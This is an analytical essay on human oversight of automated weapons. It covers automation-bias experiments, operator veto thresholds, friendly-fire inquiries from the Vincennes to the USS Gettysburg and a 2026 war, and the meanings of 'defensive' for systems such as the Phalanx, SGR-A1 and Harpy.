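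Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was correct. Counting only rounds with wrong advice, and adjusting for differences between the groups, Kahn and colleagues put the rates at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. These rates still understate how often wrong advice overturns a correct answer, because some participants had already chosen the wrong answer and had no reason to switch. If first answers were as accurate as they were during practice (77% for cadets and 52% for the public), wrong advice overturned roughly 11% of the cadets' correct answers and 35% of the public's.

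Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and they call this algorithm aversion. The figure is probably too high. The advice was correct in only about half of the rounds, so 45% would mean that people rejected nearly all of the correct advice. The count seems to include participants who had already given the right answer and so had nothing to change.

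People deferred to the machine much more often in the two simulated drone-strike experiments in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). The first had 135 participants and the second 423, none of them recruited for military expertise. Each participant saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and the participant could then reconsider and decide whether to fire a missile.

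When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58.3% of the time in the first experiment and 67.3% in the second, even though the robot had told them it could be wrong. In those cases, accuracy fell to 53.8% and 41.3%, from overall starting levels of 72.1% and 65.0%. The robot's humanlike appearance made little difference, since participants still reversed their identification 65.1% of the time when a plain machine showed its disagreement in a text box.

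The large gap between these people and the cadets may have as much to do with the task as with training. The cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, while the participants in the drone simulation had only their memory of an image they had seen for less than a second. An operator with no separate source of information is more like the drone participants. Holbrook and colleagues say their task does not resemble real military procedures, so the exact percentages can't be assumed to hold for a missile crew.

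Nobody in the drone simulation had to hurry, so people can trust a machine too much even without time pressure. Time pressure may well make this worse. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues designed an experiment around that hypothesis in *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*. Participants planned missile strikes by matching missiles to missions, and the time requirements changed towards the end. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* offers a plausible argument, but no experiment, that fighter pilots who supervise drones could have the same problem. If a drone's software quickly lists targets for a busy pilot, the pilot may overlook a civilian aircraft that the software has wrongly marked as hostile.

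Participants in the experiments with aircraft pictures and simulated drone strikes could probably resist the machine more easily than an operator with a veto can. They formed their own opinion before getting the machine's advice, and they had to change their answer to follow it. An operator with a veto sees the machine's classification first and accepts it by doing nothing.

### Supervising several drones at once

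Researchers usually estimate how many robots one person can manage by comparing how long a robot can run without attention with how long it takes to deal with it when it needs some. *UAV-SwarmAgent* and *FleetScape*, two 2026 papers on controlling groups of drones, describe versions of this estimate, which researchers call "fan-out". *UAV-SwarmAgent* also cites findings that operators' workload rises and their awareness of the situation declines as the group grows. *FleetScape* attributes part of the problem to displays that scatter information across camera feeds, status panels and maps.

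If a drone can run alone for 50 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, one person can in principle look after six. But this number can be far too high for supervising weapons, because it assumes that each drone can wait until the operator is free. If six weapons each propose a target at the same moment and the veto window is 20 seconds, the operator can examine only two.

*Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) describes a test closer to the supervisor's problem. Participants watch a moving swarm for seven seconds, which happens to be the veto window against the supersonic missile in the earlier example. One drone vanishes during that time, and participants have to report its colour. The experiment varies the size of the swarm and asks participants to rate their mental workload. The task is easier than the supervisor's in one respect, because a missing drone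 is a visible change, while a mislabelled friendly aircraft may look the same throughout.

Research on supervising military AI is also starting to use longer exercises. In *Robots in the moral loop*, 62 cadets worked for three months with either a human or a robot adviser on command tasks that included checking targets. Both advisers gave the same support, so the comparison mainly tests how people respond to a robot in that role. Cadets are future officers, but of the people in these experiments who judged targets with a machine's help, only Smith and colleagues' participants are known to have trained for the task. Those participants used software that marked objects on the seabed, and they were not supervising a weapon that would fire unless they stopped it.

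### Why a rational operator rarely vetoes

Suppose that the operator is alert, has noticed something odd about a target and has a working stop button. Pressing it may still be the wrong choice. The two harms that determine the better default also determine when a veto is worthwhile. If p is now the probability of a wrong classification rather than of a real attack, a veto has the lower expected loss when

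p/(1 − p) > (loss from letting a real threat through)/(loss from a wrong shot).

Suppose a missed threat would kill 150 people on a ship and a wrong shot would kill the two crew of a friendly jet. The missed threat would kill 75 times as many people, so the operator should veto only if the machine is at least 99% likely to be wrong. If the wrong shot would instead kill 290 people in an airliner, the threshold falls to about 34%.

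In practice, the operator may not know which kind of aircraft a misclassified target could be. If it has a 90% chance of being the jet and a 10% chance of being the airliner, a wrong shot would kill about 31 people on average. The threat may also be less deadly than it looks, because it might miss or another weapon might stop it.

| Expected deaths from a wrong shot | Threshold if a missed threat kills 150 | Threshold if it has a 10% chance of killing 150 |
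|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99% | 88% |
| 31 | 83% | 33% |
| 290 | 34% | 5% |

The thresholds in the first column are very hard to meet when the machine is usually right. If its error rate is 1%, the odds that a given target is wrong start at 1 to 99. To justify a veto for the two-person jet, the operator needs evidence about 7,400 times as likely to appear with a misclassified target as with a real threat. For the airliner, evidence about 50 times as likely is enough.

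Suppose a clue, such as an unusually slow speed, appears with 80% of misclassified targets and 5% of real threats. One such clue raises the probability of an error from 1% to 14%, which is too low to justify a veto for either the airliner or the jet. A second, independent clue raises it to 72%, which justifies a veto for the airliner but not for the jet. Even with a third, the probability is just below the threshold for the jet. An operator who lets the weapon fire may therefore have noticed the clues and judged the odds correctly.

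The error formula can predict how often the veto prevents a wrong engagement only if d is the chance that the operator becomes confident enough to use the veto. If d counts every error the operator suspects at all, the formula will overstate the number of vetoes, because most suspicions are too weak to act on.

The calculation leaves out the law of war and also the operator's own interests, which mostly favour letting the weapon fire. The operator may be one of the 150 people on the ship. Everyone can also see that the operator is responsible if a mistaken veto lets a missile through, whereas the operator can blame a wrong shot on the machine. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, and failing to veto a wrong shot is inaction.

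If there is time, a control that pauses the engagement could be more useful than one that cancels it. Suppose a ten-second pause would settle the doubt but raise the chance that a real threat gets through by five percentage points. If the threat is real, pausing then leads to 7.5 expected deaths, compared with 150 for cancelling. Pausing becomes worthwhile at a probability of error of about 79% for the jet and under 3% for the airliner. It is much less useful if the operator has no independent information to check during the pause.

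### Training, displays and fewer targets

The comparison between cadets and the public is the best evidence here that training helps, but it isn't strong. The cadets weren't randomly assigned to West Point. They were better at identifying aircraft from the start, and they took the test three years after the public did, when AI tools were far more familiar. Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and knowledge of AI, but acknowledge that they cannot prove training made the difference.

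A little training could even do harm. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, the estimated chance of following the AI rose from 19% among people least familiar with AI to a peak of 29%, then fell to 22% among the most familiar. If familiarity causes this pattern, a short introductory course might leave operators more trusting than before. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends qualification standards for users' understanding of a system. Such standards would demand more than a course, because operators would have to show that they know where the system fails.

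Operators with some training do seem to respond to information about how reliable a machine is. The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing. The description made almost no difference in the comparison group from the public. This supports displays that show uncertainty. But the experimenters had chosen right and wrong advice at random, so the advice from the "extensively tested" adviser was no better. A manufacturer's confident description of its weapon could also lead operators to trust it without good reason. A display would be more useful if it gave the uncertainty for each target and if tests had shown those figures to be accurate.

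Other interface changes are meant to make operators think for themselves. Holbrook and colleagues suggest requiring operators to deliberate before the machine gives its advice, or giving the advice only on request. They cite an experiment in which such measures reduced over-reliance, but its participants were planning healthy meals. An operator with six minutes to examine a slow drone could easily form an opinion first, but one with only seven seconds would have no time for a required period of deliberation.

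Sounds and vibrations may help an operator pay attention at the right moment. Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, tested touch signals on people supervising autonomous ground and air vehicles. Participants rated their own awareness higher with touch signals than with a visual display alone, and their workload no higher. These ratings do not show that they would have caught more errors. If a weapon's software triggers a signal only when its confidence is low, the operator gets no warning of errors the software makes with high confidence.

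Training does not make up for a bad interface. CSET compared Airbus and Boeing cockpit designs and concluded that interfaces contribute to automation bias even among highly trained pilots. It found no design philosophy free of risk. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warned that decision aids raise problems of accountability that designers do not always recognise. One example is a console that has a stop button but nothing to check the classification against, which leaves the operator responsible for errors they have no way to find.

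The simplest remedy to justify is giving each operator fewer targets, because it leaves more time for each one. Research on groups of robots supports this in general terms, although none of the experiments described here measured how many wrong engagements it would prevent. Adding a second operator to watch the same targets could also help. If two people each notice half of the errors independently, together they notice three-quarters, and wrong engagements in the original example fall from 5.3 to 2.9 per 1,000. But two people looking at the same symbols on the same display will tend to miss the same errors, so the second operator should have a different source of information. Both remedies require more people and are hardest to provide in a saturation attack, when armed forces most want the automatic mode.

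## When supervised air defences hit the wrong target

Experiments give only limited evidence of how a trained crew behaves with a live weapon. But when air defences hit an airliner or one of their own side's aircraft, the armed forces usually hold an inquiry, and some inquiries have reconstructed the crew's decisions almost minute by minute. The cases below involve Aegis in 1988 and 2024, the Phalanx in 1996 and Patriot in 2003. In both Aegis cases a person decided to fire, so those cases are evidence about operators' consent to fire more than about their veto.

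### USS Vincennes and Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus, took off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airfield that fighters also used. About seven minutes later the cruiser fired two SM-2 missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The US Navy's investigators, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, could check the crew's memories against the data that the ship's Aegis combat system had recorded.

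The system's recordings correctly show the aircraft climbing steadily and answering queries with a civilian code, but the crew came to believe that it was an Iranian F-14 fighter. One operator reported a military code, probably because his equipment was still set to query the area around the airfield, where it could have picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. A crew member checked a list of commercial flights but missed Flight 655, which had left late. Shortly before the launch, people in the control room called out that the aircraft was descending towards the ship and speeding up, although the system's data showed it climbing. The investigators attributed this to stress and an unconscious tendency to fit the data to the attack that the crew expected.

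Captain Will Rogers, not Aegis, decided to fire, after the aircraft had failed to respond to repeated radio warnings. The launch required him to turn a key, so he could have prevented it by doing nothing. By the time he turned it, he had known of the aircraft as a possible threat for about three minutes and 40 seconds, more than four times the veto window against the subsonic missile in the earlier example.

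Requiring the crew's consent therefore did not protect the passengers, because that requirement can't stop a crew that is convinced of a threat and wants to fire. An automatic Aegis might not have spared the airliner either. The system had measured the aircraft's height and speed correctly but had not established that it was an airliner, and in automatic mode the result would have depended on the rules the crew had entered. A rule that allowed fire at any aircraft that approached from Bandar Abbas and did not answer radio warnings would have let the system shoot down the same airliner.

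The displays probably contributed too. The control room's large screens did not show altitude, so the crew had to read it as a number on a smaller display and compare successive readings to tell whether the aircraft was climbing. Admiral William Crowe, then the most senior US officer, recommended better displays when he endorsed the findings.

### The Yugiri's Phalanx and the A-6

On 4 June 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific, an American A-6 attack aircraft was towing a target so that the Japanese destroyer Yugiri could practise with its Phalanx gun. The gun shot down the A-6 instead. Both crew members ejected and survived.

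According to the usual summary of the inquiry, the Yugiri's gunnery officer gave the order to fire before the A-6 had left the space in which the gun could engage a target. A person had therefore authorised the firing, but not at the A-6, which the gun hit. The officer presumably meant the gun to fire at the towed target, but its radar could track either. It is unclear which mode the gun was in. Whenever someone releases a weapon that finds its own targets, it can hit something that person did not intend to fire at.

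It is also unclear whether anyone tried to stop the burst, and the gun fires so fast that any attempt would probably have come too late. The crew could have kept the gun switched off until the aircraft had flown clear, which would not have required a quick reaction. They could easily have waited, since nobody was attacking the ship.

### Patriot in Iraq

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board (2005), which reviewed Patriot's performance in the war, found that the batteries' operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

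The software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars and so would have threatened the battery itself. Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in this war, but its crews could defend themselves against such missiles. A British board of inquiry found that the software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad and that the Tornado's flight path met them. The aircraft's friend-or-foe equipment had probably failed. According to the board, the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide, and if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed. The board's wording suggests that the crew approved the shot, while other accounts suggest that the battery was in automatic mode. In either case, the crew had time to stop the engagement but accepted the software's classification.

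*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) gives the fullest account of the F/A-18's loss. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, studied its crews after the war. He reports that after the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a "second look" before each shot. They in effect added a consent step to a veto system by leaving the batteries in automatic mode but putting the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

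Radar interference then produced a false track, which the software reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the batteries to bring their launchers to ready. He meant them only to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its own seeker near the expected point of impact, where there was no missile, and hit the F/A-18.

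The tactical director had given his consent without realising it. He either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot in the rush. The clear interface that the Pentagon's directive now requires should prevent this sort of mistake. The standby arrangement also made the mistake possible, because "ready", which sounded like a preparation, worked as an order to fire.

Patriot operators can abort an interceptor in flight, and an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because he had not done so. The board thought there was enough evidence after the launch to justify stopping the engagement. Hawley calls this hindsight bias and thinks the reprimand was unwarranted, since the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. He is probably right about the blame, because the abort control was of little use to people who thought they were shooting at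 a ballistic missile.

The Defense Science Board's figures help explain how Patriot could make such mistakes while facing so few threats. It engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles during 30 days in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, or more than 4,000 friendly flights for each enemy missile. With about 60 batteries in use, Patriot radars may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very unlikely error could be expected to happen somewhere.

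The crews also had little independent information. The friend-or-foe system "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and the task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Different air defence systems did not reliably share or match their tracks. A battery could be "very much alone", sometimes with a weak connection even to its own battalion headquarters. In another incident, the crew of a US fighter mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it. According to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, the battery had mistakenly tracked the fighter first.

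The task force recommended more operator oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also wanted safe return corridors for aircraft, which would take effect before any engagement began. It still thought heavy missile attacks would require automatic operation.

### How crews came to trust Patriot

Hawley traces part of the problem to the origin of the automatic mode. An engineer at Patriot's main contractor told him that its logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s American system meant to shoot down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Few harmless objects fly there, and commanders in a nuclear war would have tolerated a much higher risk of mistakes. Patriot operates lower down, among aircraft, where the logic was "brittle", meaning that it coped badly with unusual or ambiguous cases. It also gave operators few points at which to influence an engagement.

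When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use automatic mode. Practice changed in the 1991 Gulf War because engaging a ballistic missile was too complex and too quick for people to direct each step. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but none were lost, and the Army left the war confident in the system. It then used less experienced crews and gave them less training. According to Hawley, that training rewarded "rote drills" over critical thinking, so a crew could qualify without learning when to doubt the system.

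After the losses, the general in charge of the Army's air defence school asked how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley doubts that anyone can do this reliably. He argues that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automated, and he is no longer sure what training would be adequate for the job. Heyns had warned that speed could push the operator out of the loop, and on Hawley's account poor preparation can do the same even when the crew has a minute to think.

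Hawley isn't a neutral witness, since he had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992 and much of his account vindicates that warning. However, the Defense Science Board also concluded that trust in the software was misplaced, and that conclusion is consistent with the experiments on automation bias. It remains unknown whether a better-trained crew would have spared the Tornado, given a failed friend-or-foe reply, poor communications and about a minute to decide.

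### USS Gettysburg and the Super Hornets

On the night of 21 to 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg was protecting the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea, where Houthi forces had been attacking with drones and missiles. The cruiser fired an SM-2 missile at each of two F/A-18 Super Hornets from the carrier. One missile missed. The other hit its target, and the jet's two crew members ejected. According to Military Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the ship had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

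USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18 that had been misidentified as a Houthi anti-ship cruise missile, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. It is unclear how much the software and the crew each contributed to the error. The Navy's investigation treated the firing as a human decision and concluded that the captain had "low situational awareness", which his team could not help him recover. Faulty equipment made his job harder. Conservative Free Press' *Navy’s Shocking Mistake*, a partisan summary that quotes the investigation, reports that the ship's friend-or-foe system was seriously degraded, as was a second system that friendly units use to share their positions.

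The carrier group's military lawyer did have better information. At 11:25 p.m. GMT the lawyer noticed "blue tracks", the symbols for friendly forces, on what the display had previously shown as a cruise missile. Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." The battle watch captain could have ordered the ship to break off the engagement, hold fire or cease fire. Military Times reports that he gave none of these orders for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement.

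A prompt order might not have saved the first jet. Its crew watched the missile climb, reach its highest point and turn towards them, and had time to exchange a few words before ejecting. This suggests the ship could briefly have tried to abort the shot, but only if somebody on board had already recognised the mistake. An immediate order to hold fire would have been more useful for the other two aircraft, which escaped because the ship's missile missed one and the ship never fired at the other.

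The Navy's explanation, which Janes quotes, is about people and organisation more than automation. The cruiser and the rest of the group had not trained together enough, the group lacked cohesion, and there was a "lack of forceful backup" on the cruiser. Forceful backup is the Navy's term for subordinates speaking up when they think a superior is making a mistake. An operator who understands the situation correctly and has a working veto button may still not use it if nobody on the ship is used to contradicting the captain.

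Hawley had recommended learning from "high-reliability organizations", which stay constantly alert to small errors, and gave flight-deck operations on aircraft carriers as an example. The investigations that covered the Gettysburg also covered the failure of an arresting wire, which helps stop landing aircraft, on the carrier Truman. Even good organisations evidently have bad deployments, so a weapon's safety should not depend on its crew always being at their best.

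### Friendly aircraft lost in the 2026 war with Iran

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 has produced at least one similar incident. CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, announced in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters on 1 March, US time. All six crew members ejected safely. The term "air defenses" suggests a missile battery, but the statement does not identify the weapon or describe how its operators controlled it.

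Israel National News' *American F-15s were shot down due to mistaken identification* cites a Wall Street Journal report that a Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired the three missiles. If so, a fighter pilot shot down the aircraft, and the incident is not evidence about supervised air defences. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* (2026), updated in October, lists 81 US aircraft lost or damaged in the war. It attributes only the three F-15Es to friendly fire and does not name the weapon that hit them.

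Another possible case is a US F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz in December. *Iranian missile or friendly fire?* (Stephen, 2026) reports that people familiar with a preliminary review suspected another US fighter was responsible, but CENTCOM had announced no definite finding. Neither incident belongs with the cases above, because there is no official account of what fired and who authorised it.

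### What caused the errors

Five aircraft were lost in the four cases. The table shows how people controlled the weapon in each case, what they thought they were shooting at, and whether they could have stopped the shot.

| Aircraft lost | Control of the weapon | Mistaken for | Time to judge | Chance to stop it | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air 655, 1988 | Captain's consent | F-14 fighter | About 3 min 40 s | Yes, by not firing | Crew misread correct data |
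| A-6, 1996 | Officer's order; gun's mode unclear | Towed target | Unclear | Before the burst, hardly during it | Order given too early |
| Tornado, 2003 | Largely automatic; exact mode unclear | Anti-radiation missile | About a minute | Yes | Crew accepted a wrong classification |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Automatic, with launchers on standby | Ballistic missile | Unclear | Yes, even after launch | Crew accepted a false track and misunderstood an order |
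| F/A-18, 2024 | Captain's consent | Anti-ship cruise missile | Unclear | Yes | Crew acted on a wrong identification |

Three of the five losses happened because people accepted a wrong classification. The Vincennes is the only clear case of people misreading correct data, although the Gettysburg comes close, since correct information was available elsewhere in the group. None of the losses seems to have resulted from a broken stop control, which fits the error formula in the previous section. However, five losses are too few to establish a pattern, and a navy may have reasons not to publicise a weapon that failed to stop.

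Lack of time is harder to separate from the other causes. The A-6 was the only loss in which a person could hardly have reacted once the mistake became visible. But a wrong classification can itself create urgency. A crew that mistakes a Tornado for an anti-radiation missile thinks it has about a minute before impact, when it actually has no deadline. A fixed allowance of time per target therefore doesn't settle how carefully a crew can judge, because how long the crew thinks it can wait depends on the machine's classification.

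In the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown, the tactical director also misunderstood what his order would do, a cause that discussions of the veto tend to overlook. He had noticed the track and had authority over the launchers, and the system carried out his order. A more attentive operator with the same misunderstanding might have given the same order sooner.

### Successful interceptions and the missing error rate

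These losses should be weighed against the attacks that the same systems stopped. US officials told CNN that on 30 January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely used its Phalanx to shoot down a Houthi cruise missile that had come within about a mile of the ship. A missile travelling at 0.3 km/s covers that distance in about five seconds. It isn't clear whether the gun was in automatic mode, but an operator who waited to consider the target at that point would have put more than 300 people on board at risk.

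Patriot also succeeded at its main task in 2003, which was stopping ballistic missiles. The Defense Science Board counted eight of the nine missile engagements as successes and the other as a probable success. None of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. In the 2026 war, US and allied defences intercepted more than 6,000 attack drones and 1,500 ballistic missiles, according to Khaama Press' *First US Inspector General Report Says Iran Campaign Cost $33.4 Billion*.

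The error rate depends heavily on what the errors are divided by. Hawley gives two wrong engagements out of 11 for Patriot in 2003, which is 18%. The same two losses come to about 0.005% when divided by 41,000 friendly sorties, and to roughly one in a million or less when divided by millions of radar observations. The 18% figure is the closest to the machine's error rate in the earlier formula. The rate per sortie is more relevant to a pilot who wants to know how dangerous it is to fly near a battery.

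Even the 18% is weak evidence about Patriot in general. Treating the 11 engagements as independent trials, which they weren't, gives a standard 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 52%. The rate also depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles at defended areas and Patriot had made the same two mistakes, the rate would have been about 2%, with no change in the danger to friendly aircraft.

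More data from 2026 would not solve the problem by itself. Dividing the three F-15Es by 7,500 interceptions gives 0.04%, but a fighter may have shot the aircraft down. The 7,500 figure also combines many different weapons and counts successful interceptions rather than shots fired. To estimate how well supervision works, researchers would need to know which engagements were automatic, which needed consent and how often an operator stopped one. Armed forces do not normally publish this information, and the Defense Science Board's full report on Patriot is classified.

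Wrong engagements that cause no loss are easy to miss as well. In February 2024 the German frigate Hessen mistakenly fired two missiles at an American drone over the Red Sea, but both failed and did no harm. A correct veto is even harder to notice, because the aircraft flies on. A count of aircraft shot down will therefore miss some of the machine's errors and most of the operator's successes.

A fair assessment would also include threats that the defences failed to stop. An Army investigation of the 2026 war found that allied forces had intercepted most Iranian strikes but had not detected a drone that killed six American soldiers in Kuwait, according to CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike after criticism*. Neither requiring an operator's consent nor giving the operator a veto could have helped them, because operators cannot approve or reject an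 attack on a drone that nobody has detected.

### Has air defence made thin control seem normal?

Even if supervised air defences save more lives than they take, their long use may have lowered expectations of what human control should involve, as the political scientists Bode and Watts (2021) argue in *Meaning-less Human Control*. Over several decades, armed forces have automated more and more of the work of finding, ranking and engaging targets. Operators now mainly monitor a system whose reasoning is hard to follow, with little time or independent information. Governments still call this human control, and few people object. Bode and Watts argue that the practice has gradually become a standard for what is acceptable, although nobody openly debated or agreed to it. They fear that such limited control will then seem sufficient for other weapons.

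Patriot's history supports part of this. Hawley writes that air defence systems have long operated under a requirement for "positive human control" that nobody has clearly defined. In his experience, the requirement had little effect on how the Army developed or used these systems, and officials considered it met even when control meant little more than "a warm body" at the console.

The wrong engagements themselves are weaker evidence for the argument. Besides Iran Air 655 and the Patriot losses, Bode and Watts discuss Malaysia Airlines Flight 17, which a Russian-made Buk missile destroyed over Ukraine in 2014, and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, which an Iranian crew shot down near Tehran in 2020. Iranian investigators blamed the loss of Flight 752 on a misaligned radar and an operator who fired without his superiors' approval. Like the captain of the Vincennes, that operator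 chose to shoot. These cases show that people can misuse consent, which is a different problem from a veto that has no effect in practice. One could reply that consent also means little when the operator has only the system's own display to go on. That fairly describes Flight 752, but it fits the Vincennes less well because the ship's display was correct.

Defenders of these systems answer that limited control may be the best available against a fast attack, and that armed forces have corrected their practice after mistakes. Requiring careful deliberation over every shot would put interceptions like the Gravely's at risk. Hawley, for all his criticism, agrees that a high level of automation is necessary against large numbers of ballistic missiles, where operators who intervene too much could be overwhelmed. But in this reply, the defenders only justify the standard that Bode and Watts describe,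 without disputing that it exists or that it could spread to weapons with a weaker case for automatic fire.

The corrections made after these incidents are a better answer, because they suggest that the standard can also become stricter. After the Vincennes, the US Navy funded a long research programme on decisions under stress. After 2003, the Army added oversight of Patriot's engagement decisions, put similar incidents into its training and taught operators to question the software's classifications. The Navy relieved the Gettysburg's captain of command in January 2025, and the admiral who oversaw the investigation recommended sending the report to dozens of units.

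How much these changes helped is less certain. Hawley found in 2017 that the Army had not substantially lengthened Patriot training, that soldiers still left the job before they had mastered it, and that similar errors still occurred in operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. The strictest change came after the loss of the F/A-18, when the Air Force took away the batteries' authority to fire without its specific approval, even in self-defence. Getting approval often takes longer than a ballistic missile allows, so in Hawley's view the rule effectively took Patriot "out of the fight". Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at the defended areas, so the rule was never tested against the kind of attack for which the Army had wanted automatic mode.

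## What makes a weapon or its use defensive

The case for letting a weapon fire unless someone stops it is strongest for air defences. Governments often extend that case to other weapons by calling them defensive too, but the word can mean at least three different things:

- Interception: the target is an incoming weapon, such as a missile or an attack drone.
- Protection: the weapon guards a particular place, vehicle or unit, whatever it fires at.
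- Defensive war: the country that uses the weapon is resisting an attack, or its strategy is to hold what it has rather than take more.

The same use of a weapon can be defensive in one sense and not in another. If a country invades its neighbour and shoots down a missile aimed at its forward base, it intercepts a weapon and protects a base, but it is fighting a war of aggression. If the neighbour sends a drone across the border to search for supply trucks, the war is defensive, but the drone intercepts nothing and guards no particular place. A sentry gun that fires at a soldier near a fence protects the fence but does not intercept a weapon. A fighter that hunts cruise missiles over a whole region intercepts weapons without guarding any one place.

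Some of these claims are easier to check than others. Engineers can partly limit a weapon to interception by programming it to fire only at objects that move like missiles. Whether it is used for protection depends on its location and the armed force's orders, both of which can change quickly. Inspecting the weapon can't show whether the war is defensive, and both sides usually claim to be defending themselves.

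Official statements tend to define defensive use by what the weapon protects. *Out of the Loop* (Schmitt and Thurnher, 2013) quotes talking points in which the Pentagon denied any plans for lethal autonomous weapons except supervised ones for "local defense of manned vehicles or installations". The defensive exemption in US policy is based on a similar idea. Taken alone, the Pentagon's phrase would cover a gun that shoots at people who approach a base, because it doesn't require the target to be a weapon.

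### Five weapons

The table applies the three meanings to five weapons. The Phalanx has two rows because its operator seems to have a different role against boats than against missiles.

| Weapon and target | Interception | Protection | Defensive war | Operator's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx against a missile | Yes | Yes, of the ship | Depends on the conflict | Veto in automatic mode |
| Phalanx against a small boat | Only if the boat is itself a weapon | Yes, of the ship | Depends on the conflict | Probably consent |
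| SGR-A1 against a person | No | Yes, of the border | Yes, as South Korea has deployed it | Consent, according to the maker; others report a veto mode |
| Harpy against a radar | No | Not of a particular place | Depends on the conflict | None after launch, as advertised; the maker later disputed this |
| Bullfrog against a drone | Yes, if the drone is attacking | Yes, of nearby troops and vehicles | Depends on the conflict | Consent in most accounts; some report a veto mode |
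| Sky Sentinel against an attack drone | Yes | Yes, of the area around it | Yes, in Ukraine | Unclear |

The U.S. Navy's *MK 15*, a fact file last updated in 2021, states that the Phalanx automatically engages missiles and high-speed aircraft. Some aircraft have a pilot on board, so even in its best-known role the gun can protect a ship by killing people.

The current version of the gun also has a camera for use against small boats, helicopters and drones. The U.S. Navy called this a "man-in-the-loop system" in a fact file archived in 2004, which suggests that the operator has to approve the shot. The 2021 file does not state the operator's role against boats. Martin's *Phalanx CIWS For Defense Against Rockets, Artillery, and Mortars*, a 2007 presentation from the gun's maker, Raytheon, offers "man-in-the-loop, autonomous or integrated operation" without specifying which targets each mode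 is for.

A boat packed with explosives is an incoming weapon, but a speedboat may also carry soldiers, smugglers or people fishing. There is usually time to find out which it is. Martin lists 80-knot boats among the gun's test targets, and even these take about two minutes to cover 5 km. The case for automatic fire against a missile therefore doesn't apply to such a boat, although the same gun protects the same ship from both.

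### A gun aimed at people and a drone that hunts radars

The SGR-A1 is a fixed gun that Samsung Techwin developed to protect South Korea's border with the North, and its targets are people. According to *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015), it can detect a person two miles away by day and one mile away at night. It can also give spoken warnings, recognise gestures of surrender and fire a light machine gun at up to 800 metres.

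A Samsung spokesman said in 2010 that the robots "cannot automatically fire" at what they detect. Army Technology's report on a trial that year also describes an operator ordering the gun to open fire. Velez-Green leans towards the view that a supervised mode exists, partly because the leader of the design team said in 2007 that a human "should" make the final decision, which implies that the robot could make it alone. That is weak evidence of what the gun can do, and no evidence of how South Korean troops use it.

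Speed is a poor reason here for giving operators a veto instead of requiring their approval. At night, someone running at 4 metres per second takes more than three minutes to get from a mile away to within range of the gun. Velez-Green replies that waves of attackers could overwhelm operators who had to approve every shot, and that a sniper could escape during the delay. The argument about waves of attackers is the same saturation argument that applies to missiles. The argument about snipers would justify automatic fire at people almost anywhere.

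The software reportedly treats every person in the demilitarised zone as an enemy. Velez-Green defends this by arguing that the zone contains no civilians, but South Korea has a farming village inside it, and North Korean soldiers have crossed it on foot to defect. The guns may be nowhere near the village, but a defector is harder to plan for, since he may arrive at night, in uniform and carrying a rifle, and make no gesture that the software recognises. Velez-Green accepts that an operator would probably be too late to save the first people a supervised gun wrongly attacked.

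The operator's role is also disputed for the Harpy, the radar-hunting drone. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, quotes the manufacturer's promotional text, which describes a weapon that "operates autonomously" and attacks radars after loitering for hours. In that version, the last human decision is to launch. In 2015 the company told Saxon by email that there is "always a man-in-the-loop" when its systems acquire targets, and that the loitering mode does not exist in current systems. Both statements could be true if the company had changed the product.

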